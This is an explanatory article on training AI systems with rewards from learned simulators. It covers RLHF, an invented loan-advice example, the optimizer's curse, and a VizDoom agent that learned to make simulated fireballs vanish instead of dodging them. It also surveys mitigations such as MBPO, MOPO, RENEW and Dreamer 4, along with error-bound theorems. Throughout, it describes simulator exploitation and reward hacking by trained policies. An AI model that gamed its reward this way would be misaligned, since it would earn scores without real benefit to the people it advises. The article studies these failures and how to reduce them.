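# Simulator-based reward signals for AI training: how errors in predicted outcomes can mislead the trained model

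## How a forecast becomes a reward, and how it can be wrong

A simulator-based reward signal is a score that an AI system receives during training, based on what another model, the simulator, predicts its answer or action will lead to. Developers usually score answers by having people judge how good they look or by waiting to measure what happened. A simulator removes the need to wait, but its predictions contain errors, and training pushes the system towards whatever the simulator overrates.

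### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the results of its actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule it uses to choose an action for each temperature is called the policy. At first the policy switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings widely. Training makes the actions that brought reward more likely, until the thermostat heats the room only when it is cold. A simulator can imitate the physics of how the room warms, but the designer has to choose the target temperature and the reward.

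No instrument can measure the quality of a written answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn the reward from people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers from a language model that can already follow questions. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes an answer and returns a number for how much people would like it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers.

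The whole answer counts as one action and gets one reward score. Lambert points out that standard RLHF has no state transitions, because the answer does not determine the next prompt and the episode ends with the answer. Nothing in the set-up represents the world after the conversation. Lambert also calls the reward a proxy at best, which training can over-optimise. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

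### One loan, from answer to update

Suppose a user takes home $2,650 a month, spends $2,300 and has no savings. She asks a chatbot whether to borrow $9,000 for a car at 12 per cent a year over three years. The payment would be $299 a month, leaving her $51. A simulator-based procedure could train the chatbot on this question as follows.

1. The chatbot, which is the policy, writes four different answers to the same question.
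2. For each answer the simulator predicts what the user does: she takes the loan, borrows less, repairs the old car or waits.
3. From that decision the simulator continues month by month through wages, bills, breakdowns and payments. One simulated year is a rollout, and its twelve months are the horizon. Chance plays a part, so the developers run ten rollouts for each answer.
4. A scoring rule turns each finished year into a number: 1 if the user has a working car and has missed no payment, 0 if she has missed no payment but ends without a car, −1 if she has missed a payment. The average over the ten years is the reward.
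5. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above the others more likely and the rest less likely, and moves on to the next question.

The results might look like this:

| Advice | Monthly payment | Average simulated score | Score minus the mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow $9,000 | $299 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Borrow $5,000 for an older car | $166 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Repair the old car | none | 0.2 | −0.2 |
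| Save for a year | none | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The last column determines the update. *Group relative policy optimization*, a training algorithm for language models, compares answers in this way. *CoRPO* (2025) gives the algorithm's formula, in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all answers sampled for the same prompt. After enough questions of this kind, the chatbot will recommend the larger loan more often, even though no real borrower was involved in the training.

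### Why train on a forecast at all

A rating given right after the conversation, called foresight feedback, depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the answer itself shapes that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *RLHS* that training on such ratings favours answers that create unrealistic hopes, because a chatbot can earn a better rating by making a loan sound safer than it is. Hindsight feedback comes from a rater who has seen how the loan worked out over the year and no longer has to guess.

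Rewards can be based on real outcomes when those outcomes arrive soon enough. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to predict real events. It stores a record of each prediction, waits for the event to resolve, then computes the reward and updates the model. In the loan example, each score would take a year, and by then the developers would have replaced the chatbot that gave the advice. Each prompt would also need real borrowers willing to act on the advice and accept the consequences, and Lambert reports that OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model.

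To learn from reality that a piece of advice is bad, somebody has to follow it, and some of the people who do could end up worse off. Liang and colleagues say they use simulation because exposing real people to real consequences is materially and ethically difficult. Simulation also makes the outcomes in the table comparable, because a real borrower lives through only one year after one decision, while a simulator can test all four pieces of advice starting from the same bank balance and the same car.

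### Where the simulator sits

In the loan procedure, no human judges the prediction before it is used to update the model. The simulator works as a **forecaster** whose scored output is the reward. A forecaster could also skip the readable account of the year and return a score of 0.8 directly from the advice, which takes less compute but leaves less for anyone to inspect.

Simulators already rank options outside training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulators that predict webpages, program output and user replies, describe one for software engineering that writes imaginary test reports for candidate repairs to a program and picks the best-scoring candidate before anyone runs the real tests. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses predicted consequences during training. The critic, a network that estimates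 how much reward is still to come, takes these predictions as input and shapes the update of the policy. The forecast therefore adjusts the credit that each action receives but does not replace the final reward. The paper contrasts this with an earlier web agent that consults its simulator before every action, even after deployment. If the simulator is faulty, an agent that consults it improves as soon as its developers install a better one, whereas a policy trained on it keeps the behavior it learned even after the simulator is removed.

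The simulator can supply **evidence to a rater**, a person or another language model that reads the simulated year and then rates the advice. Liang and colleagues use this arrangement, in which a conversation leads to a decision, the simulator predicts the outcome, the rater rates the advice, and the model is updated. The rater can doubt an implausible story and notice things that a fixed scoring rule leaves out, such as that the user missed no payments but stopped seeing her dentist. But the rater sees only what the simulator has written, and will probably miss a wrong bank balance if the rest of the year is plausible.

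The simulator becomes an **environment** when the policy keeps acting inside it. The chatbot would then talk to the simulated borrower again in April, read her new balance, and advise on the next bill. Li and colleagues describe DreamGym, a system of this type for web tasks. A model predicts the next state and the reward after every action, and the agent trains without access to real websites. A wrong prediction in an environment can distort the score, and it also changes the state in which the policy acts next, so the policy trains on situations that no real borrower will face. User simulators, language models that play the human in a conversation with the policy, are also environments.

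### Wrong predictions and wrong scores

Suppose the simulator keeps the user's wages steady, but her employer cuts her hours every winter, so she takes home an average of $60 a month less than predicted. This systematic difference between predicted and real outcomes is called simulator bias. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the error from random variation between them but doesn't remove the bias, so an average over ten thousand simulated years would still overstate her pay by about $60 a month.

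Errors compound in a rollout because the simulator starts each step from its own previous prediction. If it fails to predict a breakdown in March, the simulated account has too much money in April, and that surplus may cover a bill in May that the real user could not have paid. The errors tend to grow with the horizon, at a rate that depends on the simulator and the task.

With $60 less a month, the user who takes the $9,000 loan is $9 short every month instead of having $51 left over. She has nothing to fall back on and eventually misses a payment, so the real score of that advice is close to −1. The simulator gave it 0.8, and training has made it more likely. This is called simulator exploitation. The policy gains reward from behaviour that the simulator rates wrongly, without a matching gain in reality. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the training algorithm raises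 the probability of high-scoring answers, including overrated ones.

A simulator that is accurate for ordinary answers can still mislead the chatbot, because training changes which answers the simulator has to score. Li and colleagues describe this problem for simulators used as training environments. As the agent explores states the simulator wasn't trained on, the simulated responses drift away from those of any real environment. Testing the simulator's accuracy on answers the chatbot gave before training would therefore miss the errors that matter most afterward.

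*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition in terms of rankings. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A simulator and the real world form an exploitable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

A chatbot that always recommends the larger loan and one that always recommends the smaller meet this definition. The simulator scores the first higher, 0.8 to 0.6, but its true score is −1, against about 0.6 for the second. The definition is broader than exploitation in training, since it only requires that such a reversal exist somewhere among the available policies, and a given training run may never come near one. Inaccuracy alone does not meet the definition, because a simulator that rates every policy half a point too high still puts them in the right order.

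The same paper distinguishes this from reward hacking, for which it uses the same pair of inequalities but with two reward functions in the same world. In reward hacking, the score can be wrong even when the predicted events are entirely correct. For example, the simulator may correctly predict that the user will keep up her payments by giving up dental treatment, and the scoring rule may still award a 1. Better data on borrowers would correct the predicted wages but not this score. A check against reality can distinguish the two faults if someone compares the predicted and actual events of each month as well as the final scores. If the events match but the scores differ, the fault is probably in the scoring rule.

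### The highest of sixteen forecasts

Even a simulator that is right on average tends to overestimate the answer it scores highest, because an answer is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by uncertain estimates of their value.

Suppose sixteen answers are equally good for the user, each with a true value of 0, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single forecast has about a 4% chance of exceeding 1.72, but the chance that at least one of the sixteen does is about one half. The highest of sixteen forecasts averages 1.77, and the highest of four averages 1.03. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives both averages. Since every answer has a true value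 of 0, the winner's apparent advantage is entirely error.

The overstatement grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, gives √(2 ln N) as an upper limit for the average maximum. For a million candidates, that is about 5.3. The limit assumes a normal distribution. If a forecaster occasionally makes enormous mistakes, the top score climbs much faster.

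Answers usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest forecast brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. In Hu and Tang's formula, the real share of the chosen answer's forecast lead over the average is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors specific to each answer. With s = e = 1 and sixteen answers, the chosen answer leads the average by 2.50 in the forecast and by 1.25 in truth. If the errors are three times as large, the forecast lead rises to 5.6 while the true lead falls to 0.56. The larger forecast lead comes from the less accurate forecaster, which is a good reason not to treat a rising reward curve as evidence of progress.

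Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. They scored each version on a small test set and on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 test questions, the winning version's true lead was only 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. When they reused the same 16 questions in each round, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the held-back questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The noise in these experiments came from having few questions rather than from forecasting the future, but choosing the highest noisy score inflates the result in the same way.

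Unlike a single choice, reinforcement learning repeats the comparison many times. If the simulator's error on an answer is independent at each attempt, overestimates and underestimates cancel over many updates, though they make training slow and erratic. But if the simulator makes the same mistake about the same kind of answer every time, every update pushes the policy in the same direction. Among the sixteen equal answers, the policy would settle on the one with the largest fixed overestimate and keep receiving 1.77 for it.

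A simulator error misleads training only if it differs between the compared answers. Adding 3 to every simulated score in the loan table also raises the mean by 3, so the last column stays the same. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why this holds in general. The expected update multiplies each reward by the change in the log-probability of the answer that received it. A constant b added to all rewards therefore contributes b times the summed change in the probabilities of all possible answers. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so b does not affect the expected update.

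Errors cancel only when they are the same in every score, and a simulator can make the same mistake about the world after every answer without changing every score equally. For example, the missing $60 a month affects the user whichever advice she follows. She still has $124 to spare with the smaller loan and $290 without a loan, so the scores of those three answers don't change when the $60 is counted. Only the score for the $9,000 loan drops, from 0.8 to −1. Liang and colleagues argue that inaccuracies in their simulated outcomes are independent of what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. That is true of the wage in this example, which the chatbot cannot affect. But its advice affects whether she borrows, so it can gain 1.8 unearned points by recommending the $9,000 loan.

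## A game-playing agent trained inside a learned simulator

The loan example is invented, but the same failure has happened in a video game. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a policy to dodge fireballs using only a learned simulator's predictions of the game, then ran it in the real game. The score in both is the number of time steps the player survives, so the difference between the two scores measures the simulator's error in predicting the policy's performance.

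### Learning the game from random play

The game is Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, which is a research platform based on the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. An episode ends when the player dies or after 2,100 time steps, about a minute. The task counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 consecutive episodes.

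Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of a player moving at random. They trained the first two parts of their system on these recordings and the third on the output of the first two.

- The image encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers, from which a second network can roughly redraw the picture.
- The predictor is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. It takes the current 64 numbers and the player's move, and returns probabilities for the next 64 numbers and for the player's death.
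- The controller is the policy. It multiplies the 64 numbers and the predictor's memory by a set of weights to choose a move. It has only 1,088 weights, against about 1.7 million in the predictor.

Once trained, the predictor can run without the game, and the controller did all its training inside it. At each step, the predictor draws the next 64 numbers from its probabilities, the controller picks a move, and both become the input for the following step. The simulated episode ends when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50 per cent. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time, averaged each version's survival time over 16 simulated episodes, and generated the next 64 versions from the better ones.

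### Fireballs that disappeared

In the first experiments, the controller scored well without learning to dodge. In some episodes, it moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. In the real game, no movement makes a fireball vanish, and it hits a player who doesn't step aside.

The predictor had learned what usually follows the moves of a random player. Training led the agent to move in ways a random player rarely does, so the recordings contained little evidence of what would follow. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the simulator couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The real game stores each fireball as an object with a position, but in the simulator a fireball is only a pattern in the predictor's numbers, which an unusual series of inputs can erase.

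The controller could also read the predictor's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine, and they think this access made it easier for the controller to find movements that manipulate the simulator. In their other experiment, a car-racing game, access to the memory did no such harm and helped the controller drive well enough to solve the task. But that controller trained in the real game, so a wrong prediction could not earn it any reward.

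### What randomness changed

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by adding randomness. The predictor describes the next state as a mixture of several bell curves, so one curve can represent a monster firing and another the monster holding its fire. The simulator draws the next state from this mixture, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the simulator nearly always produces the most likely state, and raising the temperature makes unlikely states more common.

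They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 episodes of the real game. The figures are average survival in time steps, with the spread between episodes after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
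| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the simulator never switched to the less likely outcome in which a fireball forms. The simulator was broken rather than exploited. Almost any policy would have survived in it, so the reward carried no information about dodging, and the trained controller did about as well in the real game as a random player.

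At a temperature of 1.00, the monsters fired and the controller learned something useful, though the simulator still overstated its survival by 277 steps. At 1.15, the simulator instead understated the controller's survival by 174 steps. In the real game, this controller survived 224 steps longer than the one trained at 1.00, a difference of about three times the standard error from variation between episodes. That standard error doesn't account for randomness in training, which could make one controller better than another at the same temperature.

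Randomness probably works because a trick like extinguishing a fireball depends on a particular sequence of predicted states. When the random draws vary, the same movements lead to different sequences, and the trick succeeds only some of the time. Stepping out of a fireball's path succeeds most of the time, so it brings more reward on average.

Too much randomness spoils the training signal. Simulated fireballs swerve unpredictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so good moves go unrewarded. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller barely passed the 750-step threshold, although its results varied much less between episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber describe temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability.

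A developer with only the simulated scores would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller without the real game but needed test episodes in it to learn that 1.15 was the best temperature.

### Short rollouts and fresh data

Random play was enough to train the simulator for Take Cover because the whole game happens in one room. In a longer game, a random player never reaches the later stages, so the simulator cannot learn them. For such games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the trained policy plays the real game, the recordings are used to improve the simulator, and the policy trains in the improved version. This loop should also correct exploits, because a policy that relies on vanishing fireballs gets hit in the real game and the next simulator learns from the recording.

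*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) combined the loop with short rollouts in a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The method was tested on virtual bodies that learn to move, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". The "real" environment in these tests is a physics program, which the learned simulator imitates. MBPO repeats four steps.

1. The policy acts in the real environment and adds what happens to a store of real data.
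2. Several networks learn from the store to predict the next state and reward, each from a different resampling of the data.
3. The simulator starts from a randomly chosen real state and predicts k steps ahead under the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
4. The policy trains on these predicted steps.

A task lasts 1,000 steps, but rollouts can be much shorter because the store contains real states from every stage of the task and a critic estimates the reward beyond the end of each rollout. Prediction errors therefore compound over only k steps.

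On the ant task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did after 3 million without a simulator. On the hopper task, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The policy learned less well with 200-step rollouts, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

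Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation by comparing a trained hopper policy's predicted rewards with its real ones, and found that the two were highly correlated. Across the other tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate real rewards, whereas exploitation would have made it overestimate them. In a separate test, they trained a simulator on one policy's data, then kept changing the policy without updating the simulator. Prediction error grew as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the simulator had learned from more data.

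The method takes extra computing time. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) says it requires 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as the underlying algorithm alone, and argues that short rollouts cannot eliminate exploitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches the method. It says that training typically uses 5 to 20 predicted steps for each real one once the simulator is good enough to trust, and that the real steps are essential for limiting simulator bias.

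Short rollouts limit what a policy can learn from the simulator about distant consequences. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, put the longest useful rollout at around 15 to 20 steps for simulators of the type they used. To look further ahead, they added a second simulator that covers the same period in fewer, longer steps. The system worked but earned no more reward than conventional methods, and they identify the policy's exploitation of errors in the second simulator as a central obstacle. Predicting fewer steps is therefore not enough if each step becomes harder to predict.

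### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Collecting new data means letting a half-trained policy act in the real world, which is dangerous when it drives a car or treats a patient. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by using only a fixed set of recordings. But the policy then never tries its exploits in the real world during training, so no new data corrects the simulator errors they rely on.

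Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from MBPO and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain. For a state s and an action a, the policy receives

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, u is an estimate of the simulator's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate comes from the spread of the networks' predictions. Suppose one action promises a reward of 5 with an uncertainty of 4, and another promises 3 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalised rewards are 1 and 2.5, so training favours the second action.

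Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the simulator's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised total cannot exceed its real total. Training the policy to increase its penalised total therefore raises a lower limit on its real performance. The proof assumes a reliable u, but in practice they estimate u with a rule of thumb. In the fireball game, the penalty would help if the networks disagreed about whether the fireball vanishes or hits. If they had all learned the same false pattern from the same recordings, they would agree, so u would be small and the penalty would barely reduce the exploit's reward.

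In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. When uncertainty passes a threshold, the simulator moves the policy into a state it cannot leave. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MOReL often attaches a large negative reward to this state. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty, unlike a cut-off, lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

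On standard sets of recorded data, MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty, and the best earlier methods that use no simulator, while MOReL matched or exceeded the best results of its time. MOPO also beat the same methods on two further tasks that required behaviour the recordings didn't contain.

Even if the penalty prevents every exploit, it can discourage good actions that are rare in the data and leave the policy worse than the people it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the recordings include it.

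Exploitation also occurs with physical robots. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that chose their actions by predicting video of the result of each. The planner exploited errors in the predictions and in the reward, and performance became inconsistent. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data, so the method can be used beyond physics simulators.

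### Repairing the simulator with comparisons

Penalties keep a policy away from the simulator's errors but don't correct them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) aims to correct them without collecting new recordings. It relies on people, who may notice when a simulation breaks the laws of physics even if they can't demonstrate the task themselves.

RENEW asks that person which of two simulated routes is more realistic, rather than which does the task better. Suppose one route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which does the task better might choose the shortcut and so reward the exploit.

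The answers train the simulator, in much the same way that comparisons train a reward model in RLHF. For two simulated events A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to each event. If the simulator gives a probability of 0.2 to a player stopping at a wall and 0.6 to the player passing through it, the formula predicts that the person will prefer the stop with a probability of only 0.25. When the person does prefer it, training raises the probability of the stop relative to that of the passage.

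RENEW concentrates these questions where the simulator is least certain. It trains three networks, measures their disagreement, and chooses high-disagreement states more often as starting points. From each starting state, the simulator generates several possible next steps. RENEW pairs the most realistic one with each of the others and trains the simulator on the pairs. It then measures disagreement again and starts another round.

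The experiments used mazes and small puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Learning a simulator from comparisons alone required about a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy that came from 1,000 recorded steps. Repairing a simulator that already worked required far fewer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained maze simulators on 500 recorded steps per network, then gave each 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of steps predicted correctly, and its third column is for the same procedure with starting states chosen uniformly at random.

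| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform choice | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Most of the improvement in the larger mazes came from the comparisons themselves. Choosing uncertain states added about two percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Choosing which states to compare mattered more in Sokoban, where 100,000 comparisons from uniformly chosen states raised the simulator's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling overwrites predictions that were already correct.

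RENEW did less well on two control tasks with continuous motion, a car on a hill and a swinging two-part arm. With two candidates per question, uniform choice gave lower error than RENEW on both. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that disagreement between networks is a less reliable sign of error in such tasks. The same problem could affect MOPO and MOReL, which both depend on estimates of uncertainty.

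In these experiments, a program with access to the true next state, rather than a person, picked whichever candidate was closer to it, so the results don't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only the simulator's errors and didn't train a policy in the repaired version, so it is unknown whether exploitation decreased. At 94.9 per cent accuracy, a ten-step rollout in the largest maze has about a 59 per cent chance of containing no error, if errors are independent, compared with about 28 per cent before the repair. A policy trained in the repaired simulator could still learn to exploit the remaining errors.

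The method also depends on people being able to see the errors. A viewer would reject a fireball that vanishes in mid-air, but few people could tell from a simulated bank statement that the borrower's wages are $60 too high.

### Diamonds from recorded play

The strongest evidence that a policy can learn in a simulator and succeed in the real task comes from the building game Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds without playing the real game. To get a diamond, players have to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig for ore, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it learned over 100 million steps in the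 real game.

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which included the players' actions and events such as obtaining an item. These recordings are much better material than the random play in the fireball experiment, because they show what happens when competent players pursue goals. Training had three stages. A large network first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards from the recorded events. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on simulated play improved the policy.

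Several design choices make it harder for the policy to exploit the simulator's errors. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation, as in MBPO. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version that imitates the human players, and so close to behaviour in the simulator's training data. The part of the network that predicts frames gets no information about the policy's task, so the policy can change the predicted future only through its actions. Hafner and colleagues also trained frame prediction on an even sample of the recordings, without the extra clips of successful play used to train the policy. Including those clips might have taught the simulator to predict success too often.

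The policy played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each in a new random world and starting with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent, or about seven episodes. A policy that only imitated the players, built on the language and vision model Gemma 3, made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Part of that lead comes from the simulator's better internal representation of the game. Training on simulated play also raised success rates compared with Dreamer 4's own imitation stage, with larger gains for harder items. The policy followed a fixed list of instructions from one item to the next, so it did not have to work out the order of the tasks.

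Hafner and colleagues also checked the simulator separately from the policy. A person using a mouse and keyboard tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft simulator tested. Oasis often added large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks, so a policy rewarded for building could have collected rewards there for walls it never built. A test with a human player can reveal faults like this before training begins, though a person trying to build a wall normally won't try the strange movements that a policy may discover during training.

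Dreamer 4's simulator still has errors that a policy could exploit. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. Its accuracy also depends on what the recordings cover. When Hafner and colleagues trained a version only on video from the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, it predicted poorly in the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock. When they added video of the Nether and the game's third region, without records of the players' actions there, the simulator predicted the effects of actions in both regions with roughly 80 per cent of the accuracy it reached when trained with all the action records.

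## What can be proved about prediction error and planning length

In the game experiments, developers found usable rollout lengths by trial and error. Several mathematical results relate usable rollout length to the size of a simulator's one-step errors. They also show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking of policies.

### Compounding error

If a simulator predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, its chance of getting two steps right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Its chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance is about 82 per cent for 20 steps and 37 per cent for 100.

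Neither condition holds exactly in practice. A loan simulator that overstates a user's wages in January will probably overstate them in February too, so its errors aren't independent. Other errors cancel out over time. If the simulator predicts a repair bill in March but the bill comes in April, the predicted and real bank balances match again by May.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reach the same figure without assuming independence. They measure how far two sets of probabilities overlap. If a car has a 30 per cent chance of breaking down this month and the simulator predicts 25 per cent, the overlap is the smaller probability of a breakdown plus the smaller probability of no breakdown, 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95. Call the missing part δ, here 0.05, and suppose that δ is no larger than this in any state or for any action. Each step preserves at least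 a share 1 − δ of the overlap that remains, so after t steps the overlap between the predicted and real states is at least

(1 − δ)ᵗ.

With δ = 0.05 and 20 steps, the overlap is 36 per cent in the worst case. It is larger if wrong predictions later rejoin the real course of events.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, shows that if a simulator's one-step predictions are close to reality in every state, the total reward it predicts for any policy is close to the real total. But the possible difference grows roughly with the square of the planning length.

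The lemma measures planning length through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its full value, so distant rewards matter less. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If each step pays between 0 and 1, h is also the largest total that any policy can earn. Write V(π) for the discounted total of a policy π, and ε_R for the simulator's largest error in the reward of one step. The lemma is then

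|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ h·ε_R + γ·h²·δ.

h is squared because one wrong next state can change all the reward still to come, which is at most h, and the simulator can make this mistake at each of roughly h steps. A forecaster that returns a score without writing out the intervening months has only one step, so γ = 0 and the limit shrinks to ε_R. Errors no longer compound, but ε_R may be large because the forecaster has to predict the whole year's result at once.

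Lobel and Parr show that the formula exaggerates the damage over long horizons. It lets the simulator misplace a further share δ of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. By tracking the remaining overlap instead, they obtain the limit

h − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The table compares the two limits for a simulator that predicts rewards perfectly, so that ε_R = 0.

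| Effective horizon, also the largest possible total | One-step error δ | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 495 | 83 |

An error limit of 495 is useless when the total reward cannot exceed 100. The new limit is informative in every row. Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error reaches this limit, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. In their case, the real world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the simulator predicts a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward.

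The lemma compares one policy's scores in the simulator and in reality, but developers also want to know how good their trained policy is. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that scores best in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the lemma's limit, because the simulator's score may be too high for the first and too low for the second. For a horizon of 10 and a δ of 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.7 out of 10.

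### Reversed rankings

A small prediction error can reverse which of two policies scores higher, and training depends on that ranking. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for every day it runs, and its operator can use one of two oils. Oil A is harmless, while oil B has a 1 per cent chance each day of destroying the machine. A simulator swaps the effects of the two oils. For either oil, the probabilities it predicts for the next day are within 1 percentage point of the true ones, but a policy trained in it will choose oil B.

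*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts this as exploitation, like the reversal in the loan example. Its main theorem is that, with two exceptions, a simulator and the real world form an exploitable pair on any set of policies that contains some policy along with all small adjustments to that policy's probabilities.

One exception is a *trivial* simulator or world, in which every policy earns the same total, so there is no ranking to reverse. The fireball simulator was nearly trivial at its lowest temperature. The other exception is an *equivalent* simulator, which may be inaccurate but ranks all policies in their true order, including ties.

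Two rankings that aren't equivalent must disagree about some pair of policies. Either they put the pair in opposite orders, which is exploitation by definition, or one ranks the two policies equally and the other doesn't. The theorem also rules out an imperfect simulator whose only fault is to miss some differences between policies without ever reversing one.

### The two gradients

In the proof, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The gradient of a score is the change to these probabilities that raises the score fastest. Every policy has one gradient for its simulated score and another for its real score.

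Suppose a chatbot recommends a loan to salaried users with probability p and to self-employed users with probability q. Near the current policy, the simulated score rises by 1 for each unit of p or q, while the real score rises by 1 for each unit of p and by 1.01 for each unit of q. The simulator is almost right, but if the chatbot raises p by 0.1005 and lowers q by 0.1, the simulated score rises by 0.0005 and the real score falls by 0.0005. The policies before and after this change form a reversed pair.

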